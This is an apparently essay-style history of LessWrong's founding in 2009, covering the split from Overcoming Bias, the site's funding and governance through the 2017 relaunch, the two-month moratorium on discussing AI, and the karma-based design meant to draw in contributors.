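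Another problem with the February date on the old About page is that it refers to when Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts became the seed material for LessWrong, not to when the site opened. But on 26 February, Yudkowsky said he had not yet imported any old posts. Unless he imported them in the last two days of the month, the site opened in February and its founding essays arrived later.

Time zones explain a smaller difference. GreaterWrong dates the announcement of the test version to 04:06 UTC on 27 February, when it was still the 26th in America. Its archive can also mislead casual visitors because the old posts kept their original dates when they moved to LessWrong, which therefore appears to contain essays from years before it existed.

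For most purposes, 26 February is the best date for LessWrong's public opening. If LessWrong is defined as a site where readers write the posts, it began on 5 March.

### Hanson's explanation

Hanson explained the separation in an early version of the Overcoming Bias About page. He wrote that the blog's topics had gradually widened, and that Yudkowsky decided early in 2009 to move to a new sister blog. Hanson thought this was a good time to turn Overcoming Bias into his personal blog. His colleague, the economist Tyler Cowen, had warned him from the start that the lead authors' personalities define a blog better than a topic does, and Hanson said he had learned that Cowen was right.

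The later text on Overcoming Bias leaves out Cowen but still mentions the drift and Yudkowsky's move. In 2019, LessWrong's team gave the same reason in *A Brief History of LessWrong*, which says that Yudkowsky moved "after the topics drifted more widely". The wording is close enough to Hanson's that it probably comes from him, so it should not count as independent evidence.

There is plenty of evidence that the blog had drifted off topic. It had just finished the debate about AI. On 30 January, three days after announcing the plan for LessWrong, Yudkowsky began publishing *Three Worlds Collide*, an eight-part science fiction story about first contact with aliens, including a species that eats its own babies. Some readers had noticed the drift earlier. One replied to *Whither OB?* that the blog already strayed further from its core topic than he would have liked. Another assumed that the blog's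 "primary concern is getting to AGI".

But the drift only explains why the two men might have given up on a blog with a single theme, not why Yudkowsky wanted readers to write posts or why he didn't start a personal blog as well. Cowen's rule fits Overcoming Bias better than LessWrong, where the original idea was that good posts could come from almost anyone.

Chris Masse, who wrote a blog about prediction markets, rejected Cowen's rule altogether. In Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson*, he pointed to *Freakonomics*, a successful group blog with one subject, economics, and several active authors. He also called what had happened at Overcoming Bias a "purge". Hanson replied that he had neither purged nor expelled Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky had chosen to leave "in order to build a community at Less Wrong using fancy comment karma software". Karma was the site's term for a user's score from other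 people's votes. The About page mentions Yudkowsky's departure but not this purpose.

### What readers thought in June 2009

Three months after LessWrong opened, its users discussed why it had split from Overcoming Bias. One user suspected that the new software had been an excuse for part of the community to break away. Another preferred what he called the simplest hypothesis, that Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about direction and decided to part. LessWrong was easier to join and centred on its community, while Overcoming Bias was now openly Hanson's blog.

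The same user found a hint of this in Hanson's About page, where he called Yudkowsky his "fantastic co-blogger". In this user's experience, people often write such praise after a professional disagreement ends a collaboration, to show outsiders there are no hard feelings. But people also praise colleagues they like, so the phrase is weak evidence of a disagreement.

Other evidence shows that they remained on good terms and kept working together, even if they had disagreed. Hanson wrote two posts for LessWrong in its first week, *Test Your Rationality* and *The Costs of Rationality*, and he was one of the site's administrators. He told Masse that the programmers who built LessWrong had also written the code for his new site.

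The debate about AI just before the split probably did not cause it. Yudkowsky proposed a community site near the start of the debate, when he already knew that Hanson intended to post less afterwards. The argument may still have made a shared front page less attractive to either of them by February.

One user argued that different goals didn't justify separate sites, since Yudkowsky could have pursued his within Overcoming Bias by running the blog on LessWrong's software. In this user's view, having two sites meant more work and a divided readership, which made sense only if the goals were contradictory. Somebody answered that Hanson had been apprehensive about putting his blog on new software, and joked that he might once have had a bad experience with an over-ambitious hypertext project. This referred to Xanadu, an early attempt at something like the web, whose developers Hanson had known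 in Silicon Valley.

The software explanation is more plausible than the joke suggests. Under the January plan, a promoted post had to move to Overcoming Bias with its comments and tags, which would have been difficult unless the blog ran on the same system or one closely connected to it. If Hanson did not want such a system, the front-page plan would have been hard to carry out, whatever he thought of the community. He did accept new code from the same programmers, but it was for an ordinary blog, which is much simpler than a voting site. The weakness of this explanation is that it relies on another user's report of what Hanson had said.

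Yudkowsky's and Hanson's goals also differed more than the objector allowed. Yudkowsky wanted a community, and within weeks he was writing about why rationalists found it so hard to act together. In a short autobiography that Masse reprinted on Midas Oracle, Hanson wrote, "I'm not a joiner", and added that he rebelled against groups with "our beliefs", especially when members had to keep their criticisms private. Someone with that outlook would have little reason to turn his blog into a movement's main site, though Hanson was not writing about LessWrong.

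The most likely account therefore combines two of the readers' explanations. There were two sites because Yudkowsky wanted a community site and Hanson did not want to run one. Between late January and early March, they also gave up the arrangement that would have joined the sites, perhaps because of the software and perhaps because Hanson had always thought of it as a trial. Yudkowsky could then run LessWrong without asking whether its best posts suited a blog whose other main author disputed his argument about AI.

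### The old posts and the audience

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to move his old posts to LessWrong, and Hanson agreed. Masse noticed that the old addresses of Yudkowsky's posts now redirected to LessWrong, while four posts that Justin Wolfers had written in 2007 stayed on Overcoming Bias. In his reply to Masse, Hanson said that no other author had made a similar request. The LessWrong Wiki's page on Overcoming Bias says that Yudkowsky "and other contributors" moved to the new site. This is compatible with Hanson's reply, because contributors could start writing on LessWrong without moving their old posts.

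The redirects were valuable to the new site because bloggers and forum users had been linking to Yudkowsky's essays for more than two years, and those links now led to LessWrong. Old discussions moved too, including a November 2008 argument among Overcoming Bias readers about whether a community site could work. Their comments are now on LessWrong, beneath the post that proposed the site. Overcoming Bias, however, still has its own copy of the post announcing the test version.

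It is unclear how the 250,000 monthly page views divided between the two sites. The user who proposed the simplest hypothesis thought some people read and commented on only one site, mostly by accident. Another had a strong impression that Hanson and Yudkowsky were better together, and said neither site had yet matched the old blog's appeal.

Some readers already preferred either Hanson or Yudkowsky before the split. When Hanson invited suggestions for his last posts before he stopped or cut back, a reader on Overcoming Bias asked whether he was abandoning "the Hansonians" to "the Yudkowskyites", and requested one more post on why Yudkowsky's view of the Singularity was nonsense. Hanson continued Overcoming Bias alone for about three years, added Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman as co-bloggers in 2012 so that he could work on a book, and made it a personal blog again in 2013.

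The separation also split the 2008 debate about AI. Yudkowsky's side moved to LessWrong with the rest of his posts, and Hanson's stayed on Overcoming Bias. Anyone who wanted to read the exchange in order had to switch between the two sites until the institute published it as a book in 2013.

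## Who built, paid for and ran the site?

The Singularity Institute sponsored LessWrong mainly by paying the salary of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site and wrote much of its early content. It was already paying him, so the site probably cost it little more. A software firm, Trike Apps, built the site and ran its servers, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford let the site use its name. Yudkowsky and a few other editors decided which posts most visitors saw.

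### The software firm

Trike Apps was called Tricycle Developments when it began work on LessWrong. One of its programmers described the job on his blog, in *My First New Site is Live* (2009). Since joining the firm in January, he had been turning Reddit's source code into a community blogging platform with voting and karma. Apart from personal sites, LessWrong was the first site he had worked on from start to finish, and it was his first project in Python.

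Reddit's code was open source, so the firm could adapt its system of votes and comments instead of writing its own. The result still needed a lot of work. One of the first threads on LessWrong asked users for bug reports and requests, and the programmer said they had "inundated" it with both. He put the adapted code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where anyone could read it or propose changes.

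Volunteers found the software awkward to install, and *Hacking on LessWrong Just Got Easier* later offered them a ready-made copy that ran in a virtual machine on their own computers. One reader asked whether someone from Trike would check volunteers' code before it went into the live site, and was told yes, because "Trike develops and hosts LessWrong". Outsiders could therefore write improvements, but Trike decided whether to install them.

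Trike received little thanks for its years of work on the site. Maxwell (2013) observed in *System Administrator Appreciation Day* that LessWrong's users usually mentioned Trike to complain about bugs or ask for new features. He thanked the firm for creating and maintaining the site, and a commenter praised "Matt et al" for their time and effort.

It is uncertain who paid for the programming. The programmer's post mentions no client or fee. In later appeals for money, the Singularity Institute acknowledged "generous help from Trike Apps", which suggests that the firm worked free or at a discount. *A Brief History of LessWrong* contrasts the full-time team of 2017 with the "volunteer hours" that had kept the site going until then. "Volunteer" is slightly misleading for 2009, when a Tricycle employee was building the site as part of his job. Most likely, Tricycle paid his wages and donated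 the work to the project. If so, the firm contributed about two months of a programmer's time before the site opened, and then years of hosting and repairs.

### The institute's accounts

In 2011 a prospective donor with no ties to the Singularity Institute downloaded its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published his findings as *SIAI: An Examination*. Anyone can check his work, since MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page links to the filings for every year from 2000 to 2022.

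According to *SIAI*, 2008 was the only year in the period when the institute spent more than it received, apparently because it was using up a surplus from 2007. In 2009 it spent less than in 2008, even though it held a larger Singularity Summit, started a programme for visiting fellows and opened LessWrong. The website was therefore probably not a large new expense.

Most of the institute's income came from a few people. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Their combined $323,000 made up most of that year's donations. If the institute covered its 2008 deficit with money left over from 2007, these three donors helped pay for the year in which Yudkowsky wrote many of the Sequences. The prospective donor had expected many small gifts and was surprised by how heavily the institute relied on large ones.

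Yudkowsky's own pay is the clearest figure in the accounts. From 2002 to 2005 the institute gave him grants for AI research, and from 2006 it paid him a salary. His base salary rose by 20% in 2008. The 2009 filing shows $95,000, but Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had put his first month's pay for 2010 into the 2009 tax year. If the $95,000 was thirteen equal monthly payments, his normal annual salary was

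$$95{,}000 \times \frac{12}{13} \approx 87{,}700$$

dollars. He believed that it had stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2010, so this is also a reasonable estimate for 2008.

The analysis has no spending category specific to LessWrong. The institute's "program" expenses included the Summit and the visiting fellows, and its "contracts" included legal and accounting fees. These totals could include a payment to Trike, but nothing identifies one. If Trike donated its work, there would be no payment, and American charities do not count donated services as income on these forms. The prospective donor suggested that the institute itemise its programme costs more fully.

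The only cost clearly tied to the site is therefore the part of Yudkowsky's salary that covered his work on it. If he spent a quarter of 2009 writing and editing for LessWrong, the institute contributed about $22,000. If he spent half the year, it contributed about $44,000. The filings list his pay as officer compensation and don't divide it between essays and research on Friendly AI. His time was the institute's main contribution to the site, and some supporters worried that he was blogging instead of working on the theory.

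The institute lost far more than that to theft in 2009. An early crime report put the loss at about $51,000, but the institute eventually reported $118,803 on its tax filing, more than a year of Yudkowsky's salary. It was still seeking repayment in court in 2011.

### Michael Vassar and the decision to sponsor

Vassar took over from Emerson while Tricycle was building LessWrong. Yudkowsky reported the change in a postscript to his January plan for the new site, before the institute had formally announced it. Vassar was usually based on the East Coast, across the country from the institute's supporters in the San Francisco Bay Area. That December, he had to write to supporters about the theft.

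LessWrong was already under way when Vassar arrived, so he could at most have stopped it. Somebody had registered the domain in December 2008, and the programmer was at work by January. It is unclear whether Emerson or the board formally approved Yudkowsky spending salaried time on the site, or whether he carried on with the writing he was already doing.

The institute later claimed the site as its own work. In a notice printed with its fundraising appeals on LessWrong, it told readers that it maintained the site and that "much of the core content is written by salaried [Singularity Institute] staff members". By then, more than one salaried staff member was writing core content. In one appeal, the institute had asked readers to donate so that it could employ Muehlhauser full time, and had assumed that they already knew his posts.

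LessWrong's own About page said that Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site, while the institute's notice said that the institute maintained it with Trike's help. Both could be true if the institute had general responsibility and Trike looked after the code and servers, but a donor who read only the notice might have overestimated how much of the running costs the institute paid.

### The Future of Humanity Institute's name

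The surviving version of LessWrong's old About page describes the site as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University" and does not mention the Singularity Institute. It includes a disclaimer that neither the Oxford institute nor the university necessarily endorses any view on the site. This version describes a discussion area that LessWrong did not have when it opened in February 2009, so the original wording may have been different.

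There is no sign that Oxford supplied money or staff. LessWrong's credit to Bostrom's Oxford institute probably came from Overcoming Bias, which had displayed the institute's name on similar terms without being paid for it. Bostrom also seems to have helped plan LessWrong, so crediting his institute there would not have seemed odd. The editors kept the credit after the plan for a shared front page was dropped.

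The name had some advantages, though they may not be why it was chosen. An Oxford research centre was more familiar to readers than a small Californian nonprofit with "Singularity" in its title. The name also suited Yudkowsky's wish to keep his own cause out of his lessons. But newcomers could not learn from the About page that the site's founder worked for an organisation that hoped to recruit some of them. Yudkowsky had told Overcoming Bias readers who employed him, but people who arrived through a search engine might not have known.

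### Editorial control

The editors chose which posts to promote to the front page, looking for new substance, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. A post with many votes could therefore stay off the front page if the editors did not like it. Moderators could remove off-topic posts and delete comments from people who ignored heavy downvoting. Authors kept their copyright, but the site reserved the right to move, archive or reprint what they wrote.

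These rules gave the Singularity Institute no formal role. Its influence came through Yudkowsky, its employee and the site's founder and leading editor. An employer can encourage or discourage certain kinds of posts without a written rule. But Yudkowsky had chosen his own subjects on Overcoming Bias for years, and Hanson, who did not work for the institute and disagreed with him about AI, was also an administrator of LessWrong at first. The institute probably did not direct the site, which instead reflected Yudkowsky's judgement about what would help the institute.

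### The 2017 relaunch

By about 2017, responsibility had spread among several people and was hard to trace. The LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* page from this period describes Yudkowsky as "Departed Spiritual leader". MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, provided financial support, and Trike still hosted the site. The user Vaniver was in charge of the code, with the half-joking title "Benevolent dictator", while the user elo was the community administrator and held the domain lesswrong.com. The page has question marks beside the owners of several other assets, including the site's email and its GitHub account.

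The page gives no amount for MIRI's support, but it is more direct evidence of funding for the site than anything in the analysis of the 2009 accounts. It also shows that funding and control of LessWrong were separate by then, since MIRI paid at least some of the bills but did not hold the domain and had no named role in running the community.

Activity on the site had fallen sharply, and in 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over its administration and development. They replaced the Reddit code that Tricycle had adapted eight years earlier with a new codebase. LessWrong had full-time developers for the first time. Vaniver announced an open test of the new version on 20 September 2017, and the original version ran until March 2018.

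Vaniver, whose real name is Matthew Graves, kept his authority through the change. LessWrong's later team page lists him as "Admin (BDFL)". BDFL is short for "benevolent dictator for life", an open-source programming title for the person with the final say over a project. Lightcone Infrastructure does the daily work. Habryka's team adopted that name in 2021, when it took on projects beyond the website. According to the EA Forum, these include the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on AI safety.

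The new arrangement cost much more than the old one. The EA Forum lists three grant-makers that had supported LessWrong and Lightcone by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000, for a total of about $5.1 million. Some of this money went to Lightcone's other projects, so the total doesn't measure the cost of running the site. But even a small fraction of it would exceed any plausible estimate of what the Singularity Institute spent on LessWrong in 2009.

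MIRI is not among those three funders. LessWrong became independent of MIRI, its former sponsor, but still relied on some of the same donors. MIRI names Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, among the donors who have each given it at least $500,000. Tallinn has also supplied much of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants.

Lightcone has also asked the site's readers for money. In a discussion of one appeal, a team member thought $1,000 was a reasonable request for heavy users who had benefited from LessWrong for years, but said some individuals or foundations would have to give much more to keep it going.

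## Why was talk of AI held back until May 2009?

Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias to announce the moratorium before LessWrong opened. He had finally named his own cause in *The Thing That I Protect*, an essay that MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect* dates to Saturday 7 February 2009. On Sunday evening, American time, he published one more post on the subject, *...And Say No More Of It*, which GreaterWrong dates to 00:15 UTC on 9 February.

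He wrote that LessWrong would begin, at his own request, with a "two-month moratorium" on discussion of Friendly AI and other topics related to the Singularity or the "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement he had debated with Hanson. The moratorium applied only to the new site. For Overcoming Bias, he gave only an assurance that he was going "back to rationality".

LessWrong's About page also asked users to "please avoid mention of" the Singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, to "prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established".

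### What the two notices covered

The request on the About page was broader than the one Yudkowsky had announced. He had spoken of stopping discussion, but the request on the page was not to mention the topics at all, even as a passing example in a post about something else. "Artificial general intelligence" also covers many questions that have little to do with Friendly AI or an intelligence explosion, such as whether a thinking machine would rely on logic or on statistics. Neither notice listed other threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war.

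The end of April came 63 days after the test version opened on 26 February and 56 days after readers could first write posts on 5 March. Both periods were close to the two months that Yudkowsky had announced, and a fixed date meant users did not have to decide which day counted as the site's start.

The restriction on discussing AI was a request in form, but many people treated it as a rule, so it is hard to say which it was. In the announcement, Yudkowsky used the word "impose" and told people to "shut up about the Singularity entirely for two months". The About page used the word "please" and named no penalty. Moderators could remove off-topic posts and users could vote them down, but in the best-documented case another user asked people to stop, and the offending comment is still there. Users called the restriction a "ban" and a "bar", and one referred to LessWrong as "the still-censored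 site".

### Yudkowsky's reasons

One of his reasons was that he had been writing too much about the future. GreaterWrong lists 45 posts by him between 27 December 2008 and 7 February 2009, and most of them concern what a very good future would be like, a series he called "Fun Theory". According to LessWrong's summaries of the 2009 posts, he asked whether minds would run out of new pleasures, why a truly better world would frighten a visitor from today, and what people would lose if they replaced human romance with artificial partners. In one essay he returned to his main argument for Friendly AI, that a powerful machine must share human values.

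Yudkowsky admitted that his motive had been selfish, because these ideas had been building up for years and he was finally expressing them. He apologised to uninterested readers for having "polluted your blog". But many readers were interested. *Building Weirdtopia*, an exercise in imagining strange but better worlds, has 313 comments, and the short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* has 275. In reply to the announcement, one reader said he had come two months earlier for the Singularity and AI, and begged Yudkowsky to bring them back.

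He also wanted to protect a forum meant for a general audience, which might otherwise narrow to one subject and disappear. This concern is close to "topic drift", the reason given on the About page and the only one that users saw on LessWrong itself.

The comments beneath the announcement show how easily the drift could happen, since a post about not discussing AI started another discussion of how to build it. Yudkowsky had remarked in passing that people should work out the theory of a Friendly AI before anyone runs one. A reader compared this to the "waterfall" method of writing software, in which programmers finish each stage before starting the next, and said the method was out of favour. He would start coding and worry about safety if the program ever became good enough to need it. Yudkowsky answered that many AI researchers had tried writing something to see whether it worked, and none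 had produced human-level intelligence that way. Somebody else brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The commenter asked whether one could design a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps producing small moving shapes, from those rules without ever running the game.

Yudkowsky put more weight on a psychological reason. He thought some subjects "tend to drive people crazy, even if there's truth behind them", and gave quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem and consciousness as examples. With Friendly AI he feared a loss of enthusiasm for ordinary work. He traced the necessary steps back from the finished machine:

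1. Nobody should switch on a Friendly AI until people have programmed and taught it.
2. They cannot program it until theorists have worked out the theory.
3. Somebody has to recruit the theorists. This requires mathematically gifted people who fully accept that minds are part of nature, and a steady supply of money to pay them.
4. The project will get neither until it is better known, which may require somebody to hand out flyers.

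Yudkowsky thought that people who handed out flyers for rationality should be keener if they also thought the flyers might help a Friendly AI project, because they had one more reason to do it than people who cared only about rationality. He believed they were less keen in practice, because flyers seemed trivial compared with building an AI. He thought people came to regard the research as sacred and found it hard to care much about anything else.

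He compared this with a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen. The lawyer could do more good by working that hour at the firm and donating the money, which would pay five people to serve soup. But people who take part in person tend to stay involved, and the lawyer is more likely to donate substantial money later. Research on Friendly AI offers outsiders few ways to take part. A campaign for rationality would offer many, from writing to newspapers to getting the study of biases into classrooms.

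Yudkowsky gave no examples of people whose enthusiasm had faded like this. His evidence was mainly his own experience of trying for years to launch a Singularity movement without getting "traction". He called the slowness mysterious, but it might have been because most people who heard the argument did not believe it. His point about the lack of jobs for outsiders was more convincing, since a small institute looking for exceptional mathematicians has little to offer a willing volunteer.

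Yudkowsky also gave recruitment as a reason. He planned to recruit some of the rationalists he produced, and said this would work only if whatever had slowed the Singularity movement did not spread to the new one. After the two months, he wanted Friendly AI to be one of several causes whose supporters came to LessWrong for company and training. He thought this was enough to recruit a fraction of the users and that anything more would "poison the community". If supporters of any cause kept steering conversations towards it, he expected other users to vote their comments down "to oblivion".

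Yudkowsky likely had two further motives, though he stated neither. He probably did not want newcomers to mistake LessWrong for an AI group in its first weeks, when they had few posts to judge it by. The site also depended on readers writing posts, so it helped to keep them on subjects where they could contribute as equals. On AI, most of them would have been commenting on Yudkowsky's own theories.

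### The "Closet Survey" thread

In the site's first weeks, there was a thread called "Closet Survey" for users to admit beliefs that most of the others would reject. One user listed about ten, mostly on AI. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong to say that "oracular AI", a system that only answers questions, was impossible. He called the computer a terrible metaphor for the brain and computer science nearly the worst training for AI research. He also predicted that AI would use "large scale induction, statistics, and memorization" and almost no logic or deduction.

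Another user thanked him for stating his disagreement, but said that such topics had to wait until May and that the thread should go no further. The user added that people could list their disagreements about AI all day without getting closer to the spirit of the survey.

The moratorium surprised some existing users, who had apparently missed or forgotten the notice on the About page. "There['s] a 'LessWrong' schedule?!?" one asked. Someone thought Yudkowsky had asked everyone to leave AI alone after his run of posts about it on Overcoming Bias. A user then reread the About page and copied the wording into the thread, adding "Forbidden topics!"

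The user who asked for silence had a point about the survey, but the list was a good one, since the most capable AI systems of the following years did learn from huge quantities of data by statistical methods. In a one-line correction, a user explained that Yudkowsky did not think oracular AI was impossible, only that it was a poor solution to the problem of Friendliness. That distinction matters a great deal in AI safety, but the request for silence kept others from discussing it further.

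Someone else asked whether the ban covered "Newcomb-like problems with simplifying Omegas". In Newcomb's problem, a being called Omega, which is very good at predicting what people will do, offers you two boxes. You can see $1,000 in one. The other contains $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. If Omega is right with probability *p*, the expected winnings are

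$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

By this calculation, taking one box is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005. People who would take both boxes reject the calculation because the money is already either in the box or not, and their choice cannot change that.

Readers usually imagined Omega as a superintelligence, so a strict reading of the About page ruled out discussing the puzzle. But the puzzle works just as well with any predictor slightly better than a coin toss, and Omega serves only to keep it simple. Users seem to have kept discussing it. LessWrong's summaries list a post from around 20 March entitled *Precommitting to paying Omega*.

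The thread also included a proposal for a sister website about AI, running on the same software. Anna Salamon, who worked with the Singularity Institute and later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, thought it worth considering. With a second site, she wrote, "we could keep a separate rationalist community even after May". People on the AI site could be expected to have read the essays on rationality, but nobody on LessWrong would have to know anything about AI. The second site would have suited both of the institute's aims, because future researchers could practise on the actual problem while everyone else stayed on LessWrong.

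Another user endorsed the idea, but a third objected that people on LessWrong still couldn't mention AI in a reply, even where it was highly relevant. He suggested topic flags instead. Authors would flag posts and comments on certain subjects, replies would inherit the flag, and readers could hide any subject they were tired of. He proposed flags for Friendly AI, libertarian politics, the idea that we live in a simulation, and discussion of the site itself.

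Some users were unsure what Salamon meant. One had assumed that after April people could use AI as an example in posts about rationality, but could not write posts purely about AI. Another thought this was already the plan, and asked for an explanation because he was now "most confused". The About page gave an end date but not the rules that would apply afterwards. No sister site followed that year. The AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, resembles the one Salamon described.

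### The unnamed topics

Users soon joked about the moratorium by calling the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the *Harry Potter* villain whose name most characters are afraid to say. The Singularity Institute became "The Institute that Must Not be Named", and Yudkowsky used versions of the joke in his own essays. The About page had not banned the institute's name, but writing it meant mentioning the Singularity.

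Chris Hibbert explained the joke in *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, an entry on the site's wiki. LessWrong's edit history preserves his early wording, which says the unnamed institute is "presumably" the Singularity Institute. He may have been playing along, or he may have been unsure. Yudkowsky announced the wiki on 6 May, so Hibbert probably wrote the entry after the moratorium had ended, but he still described the nicknames as current.

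Later editors removed "presumably". Hibbert had also written that Yudkowsky "mentioned two topics that deserved a moratorium". An editor changed this to say that he "proscribed" (forbade) a moratorium, and someone eventually corrected the verb to "prescribed".

### AI returns, May to July 2009

Posts about AI did not surge when the moratorium ended. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences three days earlier, on 27 April, and was no longer writing daily. GreaterWrong lists 28 posts from the first eight days of May, none with a title that mentions AI or the Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote two of them, including the announcement of the wiki.

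Talk of AI came closest to returning on 2 May, when Paul Crowley (2009) asked in *The mind-killer* whether users could now talk about saving the world. He thought few of them would put humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years above 95%, and that many would put it below 50%. He argued that anyone who valued future generations at all should therefore regard reducing that risk as the best thing they could do. He found it striking that LessWrong hardly discussed it, and one reason he gave was "the bar until yesterday" on AGI. The About page had never barred discussion of threats to humanity in general, so users seem to have avoided more than it required. Crowley also mentioned users who said outright that they were not concerned about their contribution.

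His post has 29 points and 160 comments. Hal Finney, one of the authors on Overcoming Bias, thought political discussion was mostly entertainment and a poor use of the site's time. Another commenter made an exception for threats to human survival, arguing that because so few people worked on them, better discussion could improve how existing money was spent and attract more.

On 22 May a user called Roko posted *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*. Skynet is the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. GreaterWrong lists 60 posts from 21 May to 18 June. Four have titles about AI or the Singularity, and another four deal with humanity's survival or the dangers of excessive caution.

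| Date (2009) | Post | Author | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* | Roko | 17 | 71 |
| 24 May | *This Failing Earth* | Yudkowsky | 51 | 166 |
| 28 May | *Can we create a function that provably predicts the optimization power of intelligences?* | whpearson | −7 | 17 |
| 2 June | *Bioconservative and biomoderate singularitarian positions* | Roko | 13 | 53 |
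| 11 June | *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* | cousin_it | 23 | 166 |
| 14 June | *Why safety is not safe* | rwallace | 60 | 118 |
| 15 June | *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation* | Roko | 21 | 244 |
| 18 June | *Cascio in The Atlantic, more on cognitive enhancement as existential risk mitigation* | Roko | 23 | 92 |

Readers wrote seven of the eight posts in the table, and Roko wrote four of those. Readers did not vote for a post just because it was about AI. The scores, which include some later votes, were mostly moderate. Roko's essay on morality from the same weeks has 82 points on the later list at GreaterWrong, more than any of his posts in the table. The proposal to rebuild EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb, has 23 points from 42 votes, so a sizeable minority voted against it.

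They did argue about these posts, however. The eight average about 116 comments each, compared with about 61 for the other 52.

Yudkowsky returned to AI more fully in July. *The Strangest Thing An AI Could Tell You*, posted on 15 July, drew 616 comments, and its 137 points make it the month's third-highest-scoring post on GreaterWrong. It used an imaginary AI to ask what truth readers would flatly refuse to believe, so it was as much about rationality as about AI. The next day a user replied with *Absolute denial for atheists*, which GreaterWrong lists with 606 comments. On 20 July, Yudkowsky published *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, about gaps in his theory of how an ideal agent should choose. GreaterWrong gives it 57 points and 156 comments. It was the first time since the moratorium that he had asked the site's users for help with problems close to his research.

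### Did the moratorium help?

The comment counts support Yudkowsky's fear that AI would take over the site. Posts on AI and human survival drew almost twice as much discussion as others in June, so they might well have dominated in March, when most users had just spent months reading about the future on Overcoming Bias. Instead, users spent those weeks on self-deception, how to test whether someone has become more rational, and why rationalists are bad at working together. By June, new authors had many other subjects to write about. But the same figures could mean that the moratorium was unnecessary, since users who were free to write about AI mostly chose other subjects. Nobody can tell which interpretation is right from a single site that had the moratorium from the start.

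The ban kept some good examples off the site. Under the About page's wording, Yudkowsky could not have posted anything in March like his autumn 2008 essays on the mistakes of AGI researchers. A ban on posts mainly about AI, with an exception for relevant examples, would have prevented most of the drift without excluding such essays. At least one user in the "Closet Survey" thread thought the site should adopt that rule.

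The charge that Yudkowsky was hiding his motive is only partly fair. In the announcement, he told readers of Overcoming Bias that he had "many ulterior motives" for the new site, and named recruitment as one. But someone who came straight to LessWrong saw only the request not to discuss AI and the reason given, "topic drift", on a page that did not mention his employer. A sentence there explaining his motive would have answered the charge. Newcomers could learn what he cared about from his old posts on AI if they read far enough.

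One reader of the announcement objected to having an ulterior motive. He argued that you can only maximise one thing, so a teacher who gives any weight to recruitment will teach less well than one who gives it none. Yudkowsky replied that this might not hold for agents who reason imperfectly. He seems to have meant that people who keep asking what will help their cause tend to push it too hard and drive others away, so they may win more support by forgetting about it while they teach. On this view, the two-month moratorium was a way to make himself forget about AI, since he had shown he could not stop writing about it.

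A later reader thought that two months without talk of AI had not been enough. He called "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality" a superb mission statement, and said LessWrong would eventually have to separate from the Singularity Institute. Someone else suggested inviting other causes to recruit there too, and wondered why none had come even though Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they were welcome. The first reader then recommended Wikipedia.

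## How did the site's design turn readers into contributors and recruits?

In February 2010 a LessWrong user called komponisto described a discouraging visit to Richard Dawkins's online forum. He thought highly of Dawkins and was frustrated that internet followers picked up so little of a good thinker's quality. Yudkowsky (2010) replied in *Eliezer_Yudkowsky comments on Open Thread* that this was "more or less exactly the problem" he had designed LessWrong to solve.

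Fifteen months later a reader asked how the design followed from the problem, but nobody answered. He could see a karma system, collapsible discussions and many articles by Yudkowsky, but Digg and Slashdot had similar software. When Yudkowsky gave a reason for a feature, it usually concerned the quality of discussion, so the design's effect on recruitment mostly has to be inferred from how people used the site.

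### Getting readers to take part

In the first threads, Yudkowsky asked questions that any reader could answer. He began with how people had become rationalists, and over the next few days he asked for the most important thing they had learned, the most frequently useful thing, and what they would tell all their friends. GreaterWrong lists 414 comments on the first thread and 209 on the other three together. The posts' scores are low, so readers apparently didn't think much of them as essays. But somebody who had told a personal story now had an account and a reason to return to read the replies.

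Replies mattered to new users. Threaded discussions place each reply beneath the comment it answers, so a newcomer can argue with one person and ignore everyone else. One early user said an upvote was nice but a reply was thrilling, and suggested that replies should earn karma, though another pointed out that trolls also get plenty of replies.

Open threads gave people somewhere to put remarks too small for a post. Some users had seen no need for them, since almost anyone could write a post. *Open thread April 2009* (2009) defended them by citing the March thread, which had drawn 69 comments in about a week. The thread in which komponisto complained about Dawkins's followers eventually collected 857 comments.

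### Karma and the right to post

In January 2009 Yudkowsky cited Hacker News, a site for programmers and company founders, as a place where voting worked, and said LessWrong might copy its karma thresholds. Paul Graham, who ran Hacker News, was worried about its growth, and reported in *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (2009) that weekday traffic had risen from about 1,600 visitors to 22,000 in two years. He wanted some growth, because a site without any is probably dead, but not so much that it diluted the site's character. LessWrong faced the same choice, since a larger readership would help it find donors, but it was more likely to find researchers among demanding readers.

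LessWrong's threshold of 20 points was at first easier to reach than it sounds, because the software upvoted every comment on its author's behalf. Twenty comments that nobody else voted on were enough. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Posting now enabled*, told users that he planned to fix this but that it wasn't urgent. A user with 19 points asked in the same thread how downvotes would affect his total, then watched his question's score move between −2 and +1. After the change, a user tested it by commenting on *Zerobased karma coming through* and confirmed that the automatic point was gone.

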